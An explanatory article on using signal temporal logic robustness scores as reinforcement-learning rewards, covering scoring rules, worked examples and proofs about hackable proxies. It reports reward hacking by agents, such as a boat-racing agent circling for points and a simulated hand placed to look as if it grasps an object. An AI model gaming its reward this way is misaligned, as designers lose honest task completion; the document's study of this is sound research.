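# Temporal-logic robustness scores as training objectives for agents

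## How a temporal-logic formula becomes a score and a reward

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating what a system must do over time, such as that a robot must reach its goal within a minute and never come within two metres of a person. Engineers first used it to check the behaviour of circuits and simulated machines. Each STL formula comes with a robustness score, a real number that is positive when the system's behaviour satisfies the formula and negative when the behaviour violates it. The size of the number is the margin by which the behaviour satisfies or violates the formula. Since about 2015, researchers have also used the score to train agents. The agent makes an attempt, a program computes the score, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that later attempts score higher. The main alternatives are hand-designed rewards and rewards that a model learns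 from human judgments.

### Reinforcement learning and its rewards

Training of this kind is called reinforcement learning. At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment (a robot's position and speed, say), takes an action, and then receives a number, the reward, along with the next state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the agent's trajectory is the sequence of states it passes through during that run. Over many episodes, the algorithm changes the policy to raise the total reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive rewards for actions that bring a mug closer to the sink and negative rewards for breaking it. The reward "defines the goal of the agent", as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) puts it, and an ordinary agent has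 no other source of information about what its designer wants.

Rewarding an agent only for success often fails, because a beginner never succeeds and so has nothing to learn from. In NetHack, a dungeon game that researchers use as a testbed, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface, which untrained agents do too rarely to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate progress, a practice called reward shaping. The result is usually a hand-shaped reward, a sum of terms such as speed, distance and energy use, each multiplied by a weight that the designer picks. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, note that even experts commonly arrive at such rewards by trial and error. According to earlier work cited in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), tuning as few as four weights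 is surprisingly difficult, even in domains small enough to list every state in a table.

Agents also find ways to earn shaped rewards without doing the task. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent was trained on the game's points. The agent circled in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, catching fire and hitting other boats. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

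A learned reward model replaces the designer's weights with human judgments. In one early version, people watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one, and a model trained on their choices supplied the reward. Agents can hack this reward too. Dharna and colleagues retell the case of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but placed itself between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the judges as if it were holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth.

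*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) treats both hand-made and learned rewards as proxies for a true reward that nobody can access directly. A score computed from a formula is also a proxy, though the designer writes it down differently.

### The language and its scoring rules

STL formulas are built from predicates, which are measurable inequalities on the state, such as "distance to goal is below 1 metre". STL joins predicates with "and", "or" and "not", and with three temporal operators, "always", "eventually" and "until", each with a time window. Formulas can be nested. For example, "always, for the next seven minutes, eventually within three minutes, the robot is in region A" requires the robot to keep coming back to region A.

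*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) builds its formulas from predicates, "not", "and" and "until". "Eventually p" is short for "true until p", and "always p" is short for "not eventually not p".

The derivation of the robustness score starts by writing true as +1 and false as −1. "Not" then changes the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" is a long "and" over all the moments in its window, so it takes the smallest value there, and "eventually" is a long "or", so it takes the largest. The robustness score comes from replacing each predicate's +1 or −1 with its margin, the amount by which the inequality holds or fails, and leaving the other rules unchanged. In the table, ρ(p, t) is the score of formula p at time t.

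| Formula | Score at time t |
|---|---|
| predicate "f(state) is above c" | f(state at t) − c |
| predicate "f(state) is below c" | c − f(state at t) |
| not p | −ρ(p, t) |
| p and q | min of ρ(p, t) and ρ(q, t) |
| p or q | max of ρ(p, t) and ρ(q, t) |
| always, from a to b, p | min of ρ(p, t′) over all t′ from t+a to t+b |
| eventually, from a to b, p | max of ρ(p, t′) over all t′ from t+a to t+b |
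| p until, from a to b, q | max, over all t′ from t+a to t+b, of: min of ρ(q, t′) and every ρ(p, t″) with t″ from t up to but not including t′ |

The last row covers "p until q", which requires that q come true at some moment in the window and that p hold at every moment before it. The score for each candidate moment is the smaller of q's margin at that moment and p's worst margin up to then. The formula's score is the largest of these values. Versions of the operator differ on details such as whether p may stop holding at the very moment q begins (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018, *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*). "If A then B" needs no rule of its own because it means "not A, or B". Its score is the larger of B's score and A's score with the sign flipped.

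If a trajectory scores 0.5, any other trajectory also satisfies the formula as long as the quantity in each predicate differs from its original value by less than 0.5 at every moment. Donzé and Maler take this theorem from Fainekos and Pappas (2009). *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, the 2009 paper, also proves that the recursive rules never overstate the distance to the nearest trajectory with the opposite truth value, though they may understate it. A score of exactly zero does not determine whether the formula holds, so authors adopt a convention for that case.

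This tolerance covers the measured quantities but not timing. Donzé and Maler drew three trajectories for the formula "eventually, within a window, x is above 0". In the first, x is positive for much of the window; in the second, it spikes once, briefly; in the third, it rises just before the deadline. All three reach the same peak and so get the same score, although a slight delay would make the third violate the formula. Donzé and Maler defined a separate "time robustness" to measure tolerance to shifts in timing. The early papers that used the score as a reward kept the version in the table.

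### A worked example

An example task is "eventually within 1 m of the goal, and always more than 2 m from the obstacle", where both time windows cover a whole five-step episode.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal (m) | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Goal margin (1 − distance) | −7 | −4 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Distance to obstacle (m) | 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Obstacle margin (distance − 2) | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

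"Eventually" takes the largest goal margin, 0.6 at step five. "Always" takes the smallest obstacle margin, 0.5 at step three. "And" takes the smaller of the two, so the formula scores 0.5. The trajectory satisfies the formula and would still satisfy it if every distance in the table changed by less than half a metre.

If the agent instead passes the obstacle at 1.5 m rather than 2.5 m at step three, the margin there is −0.5, so the "always" clause scores −0.5. The agent still reaches the goal, and the clause for reaching it still scores 0.6, but the whole formula scores −0.5 because it takes the minimum. This is called masking, because the lower score hides the higher one.

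Suppose instead that the designer cares about the obstacle only on the way to the goal, and writes "more than 2 m from the obstacle until within 1 m of the goal". With the original distances, only steps four and five can give a positive result, because the goal margin is positive only there. Each step's result is the smaller of its goal margin and the worst obstacle margin before it. These are 0.5 and 0.5 at step four, and 0.6 and 0.5 at step five, so both steps give 0.5. The formula therefore scores 0.5, the same as the original one. The two scores differ if the agent drifts towards the obstacle after it arrives. If the final obstacle distance is 1 m instead of 5 m, the "always" version falls to −1 while the "until" version stays at 0.5.

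A hand-shaped reward scores the same episode differently. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) used a common type of hand-shaped reward as a comparison for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a goal and avoid obstacles. This reward subtracts the distance to the goal times one weight and adds the distances to the obstacles times another. With both weights set to 1 and the reward summed over the five steps above, the original trajectory earns 3.6 and the one with the close pass earns 2.6. The lower total does not show that the second trajectory failed, and one extra metre of clearance at step five would bring it back to 3.6. A sum lets a good step offset a bad one. The minimum in "always" prevents this, as a safety rule should, but it also causes masking.

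### From checking circuits to training robots

Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic into computer science in 1977 to state what programs should do as they run. He treated a run as a sequence of discrete states that either satisfies a formula or does not. This scheme fits physical quantities poorly. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Ničković, 2004) introduced a logic for properties of continuous quantities. Maler later recalled in *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification* that the work grew out of analog and mixed-signal circuits. A typical requirement, from another paper by Maler and Ničković, is that a quantity always stay below 6 in absolute value and that, after a trigger, it drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

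A yes-or-no verdict on such a requirement doesn't show how narrowly a trajectory met or missed it. Fainekos and Pappas plotted two trajectories that both satisfy the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One satisfies it comfortably, but the other comes so close to failing that a little bounded noise is enough to break the rule. The difference matters because real systems have noise and the models that engineers simulate are approximations. Fainekos and Pappas worked in metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, and defined the score as the disturbance a trajectory can withstand before the verdict changes. Donzé and Maler restated the score for STL and gave an efficient way to compute it and its sensitivity to a system's parameters. They wanted to guide simulations by showing engineers which parameter to change, and in which direction, when a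 design narrowly violates a requirement.

A group of papers co-authored by Calin Belta of Boston University then used reinforcement learning to maximise the score. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015) compared two objectives for an agent in an environment with unknown dynamics. One is the satisfaction probability, the share of the agent's trajectories that satisfy the formula. The other, which they presented as new, is the average score. They argued for the average score on the practical ground that it can still rank policies when none can satisfy the formula. Every policy then has a satisfaction probability of zero, but the average score still favours the one that comes closest. The score also measures how well a successful trajectory satisfies the formula. In their robot-navigation example, a path through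 the centre of the required regions scores 0.3, while a path that only clips the edge of one of them scores 0.05.

Adapting that objective to a standard algorithm took more work. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, started from Q-learning, which estimates the total reward still to come for every state and action. Q-learning expects a reward after each action and adds the rewards up, but the score is a maximum or minimum over moments and has no value until the trajectory is long enough to decide the formula. In their example, an agent must visit two regions every three minutes over a ten-minute mission. They write this as an "always" with a seven-minute window around a pair of "eventually" clauses with three-minute windows, so the agent must act for the full ten minutes (seven plus three) before it has a score.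 One trajectory scores 0.35. Each region is one unit wide, so the best possible margin is 0.5, and a score of 0.35 means that in every three-minute window the agent got at least 0.35 units inside both regions. Another trajectory never reaches the second region in the first three minutes and scores −1.

Aksaray and colleagues replaced the maximum and minimum with an approximation that Q-learning can handle. They also enlarged the state to include recent history, because the score depends on the whole trajectory and not just the current state.

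Li and colleagues moved to robots with continuous states and actions. They also used a slightly different language, because they objected to STL's compulsory time windows. A robot putting a beer in the fridge must open the door, place the bottle and close the door in that order, but the steps don't need specific time limits, and a badly chosen limit can make the task impossible for the robot's hardware. Their truncated linear temporal logic makes the windows optional and keeps the same minimum-and-maximum scoring. They gave the agent this score as a single reward at the end of each episode, and trained a simulated arm and then a physical Baxter robot that had to put a slice of bread into a toaster.

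The rules have changed little since. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) still builds formulas from predicates, Boolean operators and "until", and the sign and size of the score mean what they did before.

### Three uses of one formula

A designer can use the same formula as a training reward, as a test of the finished agent, or as a runtime monitor. Success in one role is weak evidence of success in the others.

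When the formula serves as the training reward, the algorithm scores each training trajectory and pushes the agent towards whatever scored well, including behaviour the designer did not think of when writing the formula. Throughout training, the agent can therefore learn to exploit any gap between the formula and what the designer intended.

Using the formula as a test does not affect the agent. Someone trains the agent by any method, runs it many times, and either counts how often it satisfies the formula or averages its scores. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) uses the robustness score only in this way. It trains on a different reward derived from the same formula and uses the score to compare the resulting policies. Maler observes that checking trajectories requires no mathematical model of the system, only something that produces trajectories.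 But the check covers only the trajectories that somebody ran. When the same formula serves as both the reward and the test, the test cannot reveal a mistake in the formula, because an agent that exploits the mistake still passes.

A runtime monitor checks a system while it operates, and warns a person or triggers a correction. Bartocci and colleagues distinguish this sharply from checking simulated runs at design time, the source of most of the theory. The monitor has to work before the trajectory is complete and the final score is known. One solution is to compute an interval that must contain the final score. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) borrows this method from the monitoring literature for use in training.

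In the goal-and-obstacle task, the monitor can bound the final score using only the fact that distances cannot be negative. After two steps, the best goal margin so far is −4, and a later step could raise it to at most 1. The worst obstacle margin so far is 2, and a later step could lower it to as little as −2. The final score therefore lies between −4 and 1, so the episode could still satisfy or violate the formula. If the agent then passes the obstacle at 1.5 m, the interval becomes −2 to −0.5. Because the whole interval is below zero, the monitor can report a certain violation with two steps left.

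Maler argues that a useful monitor often checks something other than the requirement itself, because once the requirement is violated, it is too late to prevent the violation. If a quantity must stay below a limit, the monitor should warn when the quantity gets alarmingly close to it. If every customer must get an answer within a set time, the monitor should flag those who have already waited for most of that time.

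### The claims made for the method

Four claims recur in the case for training on the score, and Li and colleagues make or imply all of them.

The strongest claim is that a robustness score above zero "guarantees satisfaction of the task specification". For a single trajectory, this follows directly from the scoring rules. But the guarantee covers only the formula and that trajectory, not the agent's next episode or anything the designer wanted but left out of the formula.

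They also claim that the method needs little tuning, because the scoring rules generate the reward automatically from the designer's formula, with no weights to search for. In their toaster experiment, however, they normalised the gripper's reading by hand. It ran from 0 to 100, a different scale from the other predicates, and they wanted to keep the agent from putting all its effort into one part of the task. They proposed automatic normalisation as future work.

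Li and colleagues report that agents learn faster from the score than from hand-written rewards. They explain this by noting that the minimum and maximum pick out the part of the task that is holding the score down at any moment, so the agent works on that part. The speedup is an empirical claim, and it depends on how good the hand-written rewards in the comparison were.

The remaining claim is that people can read the objective. Li and colleagues print an English translation beside each formula. The translation for the toaster is, roughly, that the robot must never hit the table or the toaster, must reach the slot at some point, and must keep the gripper closed until then and open afterwards. A list of weights can't be translated this way. However, the people who wrote the formulas also wrote the translations, and the paper doesn't test whether anyone else would read the formulas the same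 way.

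## What proofs show about agents that maximise the score

The guarantee of satisfaction is the only claim made for the method that has been proved, and the proof applies to one trajectory at a time. But a training algorithm raises the average score over many trajectories, and a higher average does not always mean that the agent completes the task more often.

### Guarantees for a single trajectory

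Fainekos and Pappas proved that their score is sound, meaning that a positive score implies the formula is satisfied and a negative score implies it is violated. Soundness requires only that each predicate's margin be positive where the inequality holds and negative where it fails, because the scoring rules preserve the correct sign through every "not", "and", "or" and "until". The margin's units and the shape of its function don't matter. In *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) note that most of the alternative scores proposed in the years before their paper gave up soundness for easier computation or optimisation.

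The guarantee about disturbances covers changes in the quantity that a predicate measures. To cover movements of the state itself, it also requires each predicate's score to be the distance from the current state to the nearest state where the predicate changes its truth value. Fainekos and Pappas score predicates this way, but Donzé and Maler allow any function. One of their examples uses the predicate "x + 2y is at least 2". A state where x + 2y equals 3 scores 1, but a move of about 0.45 in the worst direction reduces the score to zero. A designer who read the 1 as a distance would overestimate the tolerance by more than a factor of two.

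If the function changes by at most L for each unit that the state moves, the safe distance is the score divided by L. For the distance to a fixed point, L is 1. In the earlier goal-and-obstacle example, the score of 0.5 therefore means that each of the robot's recorded positions could shift by nearly half a metre if the obstacle's positions stay as recorded. If the obstacle is a person whose positions could also shift, the two shifts together must stay under half a metre.

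The score is computed only from the recorded states. Between steps three and four of that example, the distance to the goal falls from 3 m to 0.5 m, so the robot travels at least 2.5 m. It could come within 2 m of the obstacle during that step and still score 0.5. Fainekos and Pappas rule this out by requiring dynamics that move the state no further between samples than the score allows. The robot in the example does not meet this condition, because it moves at least 2.5 m in one step with a margin of only 0.5 m.

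Even when every condition holds, maximising the score can move an agent away from the behaviour with the most tolerance. Fainekos and Pappas consider the formula "always, x is between −1 and 2 or x is between −2 and 1", which is equivalent to keeping x between −2 and 2. An agent that holds x at 0 has a true tolerance of 2 but scores only 1, because each range gives a margin of 1 and "or" takes the larger margin. If the agent holds x at 0.5 instead, its true tolerance falls to 1.5 and its score rises to 1.5. Fainekos and Pappas proved that the score of a satisfying trajectory equals the true tolerance when the formula uses only "and", "always", and "not" applied to single predicates. Plain safety rules have this form. A task with a goal to reach needs "eventually", so its score may understate the tolerance.

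### Average score against satisfaction probability

In a random environment, the same policy produces different trajectories. Suppose agent A always satisfies the formula with a score of 0.1, while agent B scores 1.0 on 60% of its trajectories and −0.5 on the other 40%. B's average score is 0.6 × 1.0 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, and A's is 0.1, so an algorithm that maximises the average score picks B, even though B violates the formula 40% of the time.

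Bozkurt and colleagues decline to optimise the average score for this reason, and maximise the satisfaction probability instead.

A designer could instead cap the score, so that any margin above 0.1 counts as 0.1. B's average then drops to 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.14, and A ranks higher. Any cap below 0.5 reverses the ranking of these two agents. The table adds two agents and a version of the score that also limits the penalty for a violation.

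| Agent | Scores | Satisfaction probability | Average score | Average, capped at 0.1 | Average, limited to −0.1 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 always | 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 1.0 in 60%, −0.5 in 40% | 60% | 0.4 | −0.14 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.1 in 90%, −2 in 10% | 90% | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.1 in 50%, −0.05 in 50% | 50% | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

With only the cap, D scores higher than C even though it fails five times as often, because C's rare failures are severe. Adding the lower limit puts C back above D. D still ranks slightly ahead of B, which has a higher satisfaction probability, because D's failures are too small for the limit to affect. If the designer tightens both limits towards zero, the ranking approaches the ranking by satisfaction probability, but the score stops distinguishing near misses from severe failures and comfortable successes from narrow ones.

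Capping the score also gives a lower bound on how often the agent succeeds. Failures contribute at most zero to the average, and successes contribute at most the cap, so the share of satisfying trajectories is at least the average divided by the cap. An agent whose capped average reaches 95% of the cap therefore satisfies the formula at least 95% of the time. Without a cap, the bound is the average divided by the highest score the agent can get. For B that score is 1.0, so its average of 0.4 proves only that it succeeds at least 40% of the time.

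The drawbacks of a cap depend on the task. An agent has no reason to keep more clearance than the cap, even where extra clearance has no downside and the sensors are worse than the designer assumed. The designer also has to choose the cap, since a cap of 0.6 would still have left B ahead of A, and this choice brings back some of the tuning that the formula was supposed to remove.

*Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) sharpens the same idea by choosing a minimum tolerance and maximising the probability of reaching it. The tolerance is in time (how late events could run without breaking the formula), but the same objective works for margins. With a margin threshold of 0.1, A succeeds 100% of the time and B 60%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of reward gives little guidance. In a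 task of the form "eventually p", an agent that has not yet satisfied p gets the minimum reward wherever it is, so it has to search blindly. Their second objective, the average of the worst score under any delay up to a limit, gives more guidance, but because it is an average, an agent like B can again score higher than one like A.

Bozkurt and colleagues keep some information about margins by treating each predicate as if noise affected its measurement, so that a larger margin means a higher probability that the predicate holds. In their worked example, a margin of 0.5 or more counts as certainly true, a margin of −0.5 or less counts as certainly false, and the probability rises linearly in between. This limits each predicate's influence in both directions. They also prove that a policy with the maximum possible return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. This result does not cover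 policies with lower returns, such as 0.9. A policy can also satisfy the formula without a return of 1. In the worked example, the agent may leave a region if it comes back within one time unit, but it loses reward while it is outside.

Jones and colleagues argue for the average score, partly by proving that maximising it also maximises satisfaction probability in certain tasks. The proof covers formulas of the form "eventually p". It assumes that a partition of the state space separates satisfying from violating behaviour, that scores have finite limits, and that behaviour deeper inside the satisfying set never tends to score worse than behaviour nearer its edge.

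The proof has a gap. It expresses the average score in terms of the satisfaction probability and the average scores of successes and of failures, then shows that the overall average rises with the satisfaction probability if the other two averages stay fixed. But changing the policy usually changes those two averages as well. Agents A and B can meet all three assumptions. Suppose A enters a small region nearby, where the best margin is 0.1. B heads for a large region, with a margin of 1.0 at its centre, through a gate that stays shut 40% of the time and leaves B half a metre short when time runs out. B still has the higher average score, even though A is more likely to satisfy the specification. The conclusion does hold if successes have the same average score under every policy and failures have the same lower average score under every policy.

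Their other argument, that the policy closest to satisfying the formula still scores highest when none can satisfy it, is stronger. But "closest" has a narrow meaning here. Suppose the formula requires an agent to stay at least 2 m from an obstacle and stop within 1 m of the goal, but the only route to the goal passes 1.8 m from the obstacle. An agent that takes this route scores −0.2 on the obstacle clause, and because of masking, it can also stop 1.2 m from the goal without lowering its overall score.

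Ranking failures can also help when the task is possible but an agent is unlikely to succeed by chance. Jones and colleagues trained a simulated robot to visit a blue region and a green region every four time units over a 12-unit interval. After 1,200 episodes, the policy trained on the score satisfied the formula with probability 1, while the policy trained on satisfaction probability never satisfied it. Their average scores were 0.105 and −0.643, respectively. The score gave partial credit to trajectories that almost alternated between the regions, while the yes-or-no reward gave them none. In an easier task, which required the robot to reach a blue region and then stay away from blue regions for a while, both policies satisfied the formula every time.

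These results are about how quickly an algorithm learns. The paper acknowledges that, with unlimited training, the policy that maximises satisfaction probability satisfies the formula at least as often as any other. A designer could therefore want to maximise the average score early in training and something closer to satisfaction probability at the end.

### Units

The score for "and" is the minimum of its clauses' margins, compared as plain numbers, so the units affect the result. In the goal-and-obstacle example, the goal clause scores 0.6 and the obstacle clause 0.5, both in metres, so the obstacle clause sets the score. If the designer writes the obstacle clause in centimetres, its score becomes 50, and the goal clause sets the score at 0.6, although the robot has moved as before. Extra clearance then no longer raises the score, but moving closer to the centre of the goal does. The obstacle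 clause sets the score again only if its margin falls below 0.6 cm.

The score is still sound after the change, because multiplying a margin by 100 cannot alter its sign. But a different policy can now have the highest average score. Suppose that heading for the goal produces the original trajectory 80% of the time and the close pass at 1.5 m the other 20%. With both clauses in metres, the average is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. An agent that stays at its starting point, 8 m from the goal and clear of the obstacle, scores −7, which is much worse. With the obstacle clause in centimetres, the close pass scores −50, and the average for heading to the goal drops to 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 50 = −9.52. Staying at the start still scores −7, so the agent that maximises the average never moves, and its satisfaction probability is zero instead of 80%.

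Engineers met this difficulty earlier in falsification, where an optimiser searches for inputs that make a system violate a formula by driving the score below zero. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) call it the scale problem in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*. Their example is a rule that a car's speed must be above 20 whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute. At each moment, the score is the larger of 4,000 minus the engine speed and the car's speed minus 20. The engine speed varies by thousands and the car's speed by tens, so the score often reflects changes in only one of them. Measuring the engine speed in revolutions per hour turns the 4,000 into 240,000 and makes the problem worse.

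Zhang and colleagues doubt that any fixed replacement for the minimum and maximum would solve this. Their algorithm chooses one clause to work on, as a gambler chooses among slot machines, instead of combining the two margins. It rates each choice by how far the search has reduced that clause's score as a fraction of its initial score, so the units cancel. To test this, they multiplied one output of a simulated system by factors from a hundredth to a thousand, adjusted the formula to match, and found that their method's performance hardly changed.

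The scale problem affects searches for inputs that satisfy a formula as well as falsification, which searches for violations. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) points out that violating "not p" is the same as satisfying p, and the scale problem recurs in the paper's search for inputs that satisfy several clauses at once. Reinforcement learning on the score is also a search for behaviour that satisfies a formula.

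Varnai and Dimarogonas require a good score to be "scale-invariant", which means that multiplying every clause's score by the same positive number multiplies the total by that number. The ordinary minimum already has this property, but the property does not prevent the problem in the centimetre example, because only one clause changed there.

A designer can make the score independent of units by dividing each margin by a chosen tolerance, say 0.5 m for clearance and 0.2 m for arrival. But the ratio between the tolerances then determines which clause sets the score and how severely each kind of failure counts. The designer has to choose this ratio for the same reasons as a weight in a hand-shaped reward, and the choice is just as difficult. Clauses about distance, temperature and battery charge have no natural common unit that the designer could use instead.

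### The average score as a hackable proxy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition that fits agents A and B. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average total reward of policy π under two reward functions. The functions are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

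Their example is a robot that cleans three rooms of equal value. If the designer rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although two clean rooms are worth more than one. If the designer rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the robot never gets a higher score for cleaning fewer rooms, even though the reward leaves out the kitchen.

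Let J₁ be the average score and J₂ the satisfaction probability. J₁ ranks B above A, but J₂ ranks them in the opposite order, so the pair (J₁, J₂) is hackable. Capping the score removes this reversal, but there is another between C and D. Limiting the score both above and below still leaves a reversal between B and D.

A theorem by Skalse and colleagues suggests that no choice of limits short of a yes-or-no reward will remove every reversal. If the set of policies includes all random ones, two reward functions that each distinguish between some policies can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically. The proof is short if an agent can choose between policies by tossing a coin at the start. Two unhackable functions must share a best policy and a worst policy. For any policy π, a coin that chooses between these two can be biased to give the same J₁ as π, or biased to give the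 same J₂. If the two biases differ, a coin with a bias halfway between them scores higher than π on one function and lower on the other, which is a reversal. The two biases must therefore be equal for every policy, so the functions rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that make a new random choice in each state.

The theorem assumes a finite environment and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A finite version of an STL task meets these assumptions if the state includes the history and the agent receives its score at the end. The average score is then unhackable with respect to satisfaction probability only if all successes share one score and all failures share a lower one, apart from differences due to chance events that the agent cannot influence. A score that also measures margins generally cannot meet this condition.

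Skalse and colleagues also proved the result for the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best, so considering only good policies does not avoid it. For a finite list of policies, however, they claimed that every reward function has an unhackable alternative that does not merely copy its ranking, provided at least two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the policies' average visits to states and actions do not all lie on one line. Two policies are too few, for example, because an alternative that distinguishes them must either agree with the original ranking or reverse it. The theorem guarantees that some alternative exists, but gives no reason to expect it to be the robustness score.

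The definition of hackability identifies what is wrong with training on the average score, but it does not show that the alternatives are better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats the definition as canonical and calls it particularly strict. A single pair of policies is enough to make a reward hackable, even if no training algorithm would ever find them. Skalse and colleagues themselves say that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked. They also conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and the same argument covers hand-shaped ones.

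### Tasks that rewards and formulas can state

Formulas can express goals that depend on history, which gives them an advantage over rewards that depend only on the current state and action. If a robot must visit region A before region B, arriving at B should count only if the robot has already been to A. A reward for being at B is the same whether or not the robot has visited A, unless the state records the earlier visit. Skalse and colleagues cite a more general result from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel and colleagues, 2021), which shows that some rankings of policies, and some rankings of trajectories, do not correspond to any reward that depends only on the current state and action.

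A case with two junctions shows why. The agent can turn left or right at each one, and the designer will accept "always left" or "always right" but no mixture. If a state-based reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, then left and right are both optimal choices at each junction. An agent that turns left at one and right at the other is therefore optimal too, so no state-based reward can make only the two acceptable policies optimal. A formula can specify exactly those two policies by joining "always left" and "always right" with "or".

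Ordinary reinforcement learning may still be able to handle such a task, because adding memory to the state restores a state-based reward. Jones and colleagues do this by making each state a short history of regions. The number of states grows quickly with the length of the history. With 25 regions and at most five possible next regions from each (four neighbours or staying put), there are up to 3,125 histories of four steps and nearly 49 million of ten. For the left-or-right task, a record of the first turn would be enough, so finding a compact memory matters a great deal.

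STL formulas are worse than weighted sums at expressing trade-offs. A delivery company might accept a minute's delay to save a certain amount of energy, and two minutes to save twice as much. A weighted sum expresses that directly, but in an STL formula the designer has to turn each concern into a threshold, such as "arrive within 20 minutes and use less than 2 kWh". Once energy use is below 2 kWh, saving more doesn't affect whether the formula is satisfied. It raises the robustness score only when the energy clause has the smallest margin, and it can never make up for a late arrival.

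*Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) points out that STL cannot express how long a property holds in total within an interval. An example is "Spend no more than five minutes altogether in the noisy area", where the five minutes may be spread over several visits. The paper adds an operator that counts the time steps at which a formula holds and compares the count with a threshold. A designer who stays with ordinary STL can put a running total in the state and write a predicate about it, which again means adding memory.

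### Learning without a deadline

An agent may be unable to learn a task from a limited number of attempts, even if the task can be stated in logic. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2022) proves a limit of this kind for linear temporal logic, which has "always" and "eventually" but no time windows. The paper considers algorithms that find a nearly optimal policy with high probability, using a number of samples fixed in advance from the size of the environment and the required accuracy. It proves that such algorithms exist only for formulas that can always be judged true or false after a fixed number of steps.

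An event too rare to observe can still decide the outcome over an infinite future. Suppose an agent must choose one of two corridors and walk in it forever without falling. One floor is sound, and the other gives way with a tiny probability ε at each step, so an agent that chooses it is certain to fall eventually. Telling the floors apart takes on the order of 1/ε steps, and ε can be arbitrarily small, so no number of samples fixed in advance is enough for every such environment.

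A time limit removes the difficulty. Over H steps, the agent in the bad corridor falls with probability at most H × ε. If ε is too small to detect, this probability is also small, and choosing the wrong corridor lowers the satisfaction probability only slightly. The theorem therefore does not apply to STL formulas with finite windows or to tasks with a fixed episode length. Longer windows still make learning harder, because they need more samples and, if the state has to include the history, many more states.

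The corridor argument also applies to STL formulas without an upper time limit. Bozkurt and colleagues allow such formulas over infinite trajectories, so their result about policies with a return of 1 cannot guarantee in general that an algorithm will find such a policy in a known number of attempts. Jones and colleagues use finite windows and prove that their algorithm converges to the best policy, but only as the number of episodes goes to infinity. In their blue-and-green task, 1,200 episodes were too few for the version that maximised satisfaction probability, even though the proof covers both versions.

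## The minimum and maximum in the score, and attempts to smooth them

The minimum and maximum keep the score's sign correct, but they make the score depend on very little of the trajectory. In the goal-and-obstacle example, the formula uses ten distances, but the score of 0.5 comes from only one of them, the distance to the obstacle at step three. If the agent passes 10 cm further from the obstacle at that step, the score rises to 0.6, while a 10 cm change in any one of the other nine distances leaves it at 0.5.

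The gradient of the score lists how fast the score changes with each input. Here it is 1 for one distance and 0 for the other nine. Almost every trajectory has a gradient like this, nonzero for only one clause at one moment, except when margins tie. If the best goal margin were also 0.5, improving either clause alone would leave the score unchanged, while worsening either would lower it, so the score would have a kink there and no gradient. Random trajectories rarely reach a kink, but an optimiser does so repeatedly, because raising the lowest margin eventually makes it equal to the next lowest.

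### Methods that need the gradient and methods that do not

Kinks in the score only cause problems for methods that differentiate it, although papers often give them as the reason for smoothing. If the simulator is differentiable, a program can calculate how each action affects the later states and how those states affect the score. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) describes this approach, which passes gradients from the score back to the policy's actions. According to *Bridging Perception and Planning* (2025), passing gradients through the exact minimum and maximum is unstable, and "until" is especially hard because it nests minimums inside a maximum.

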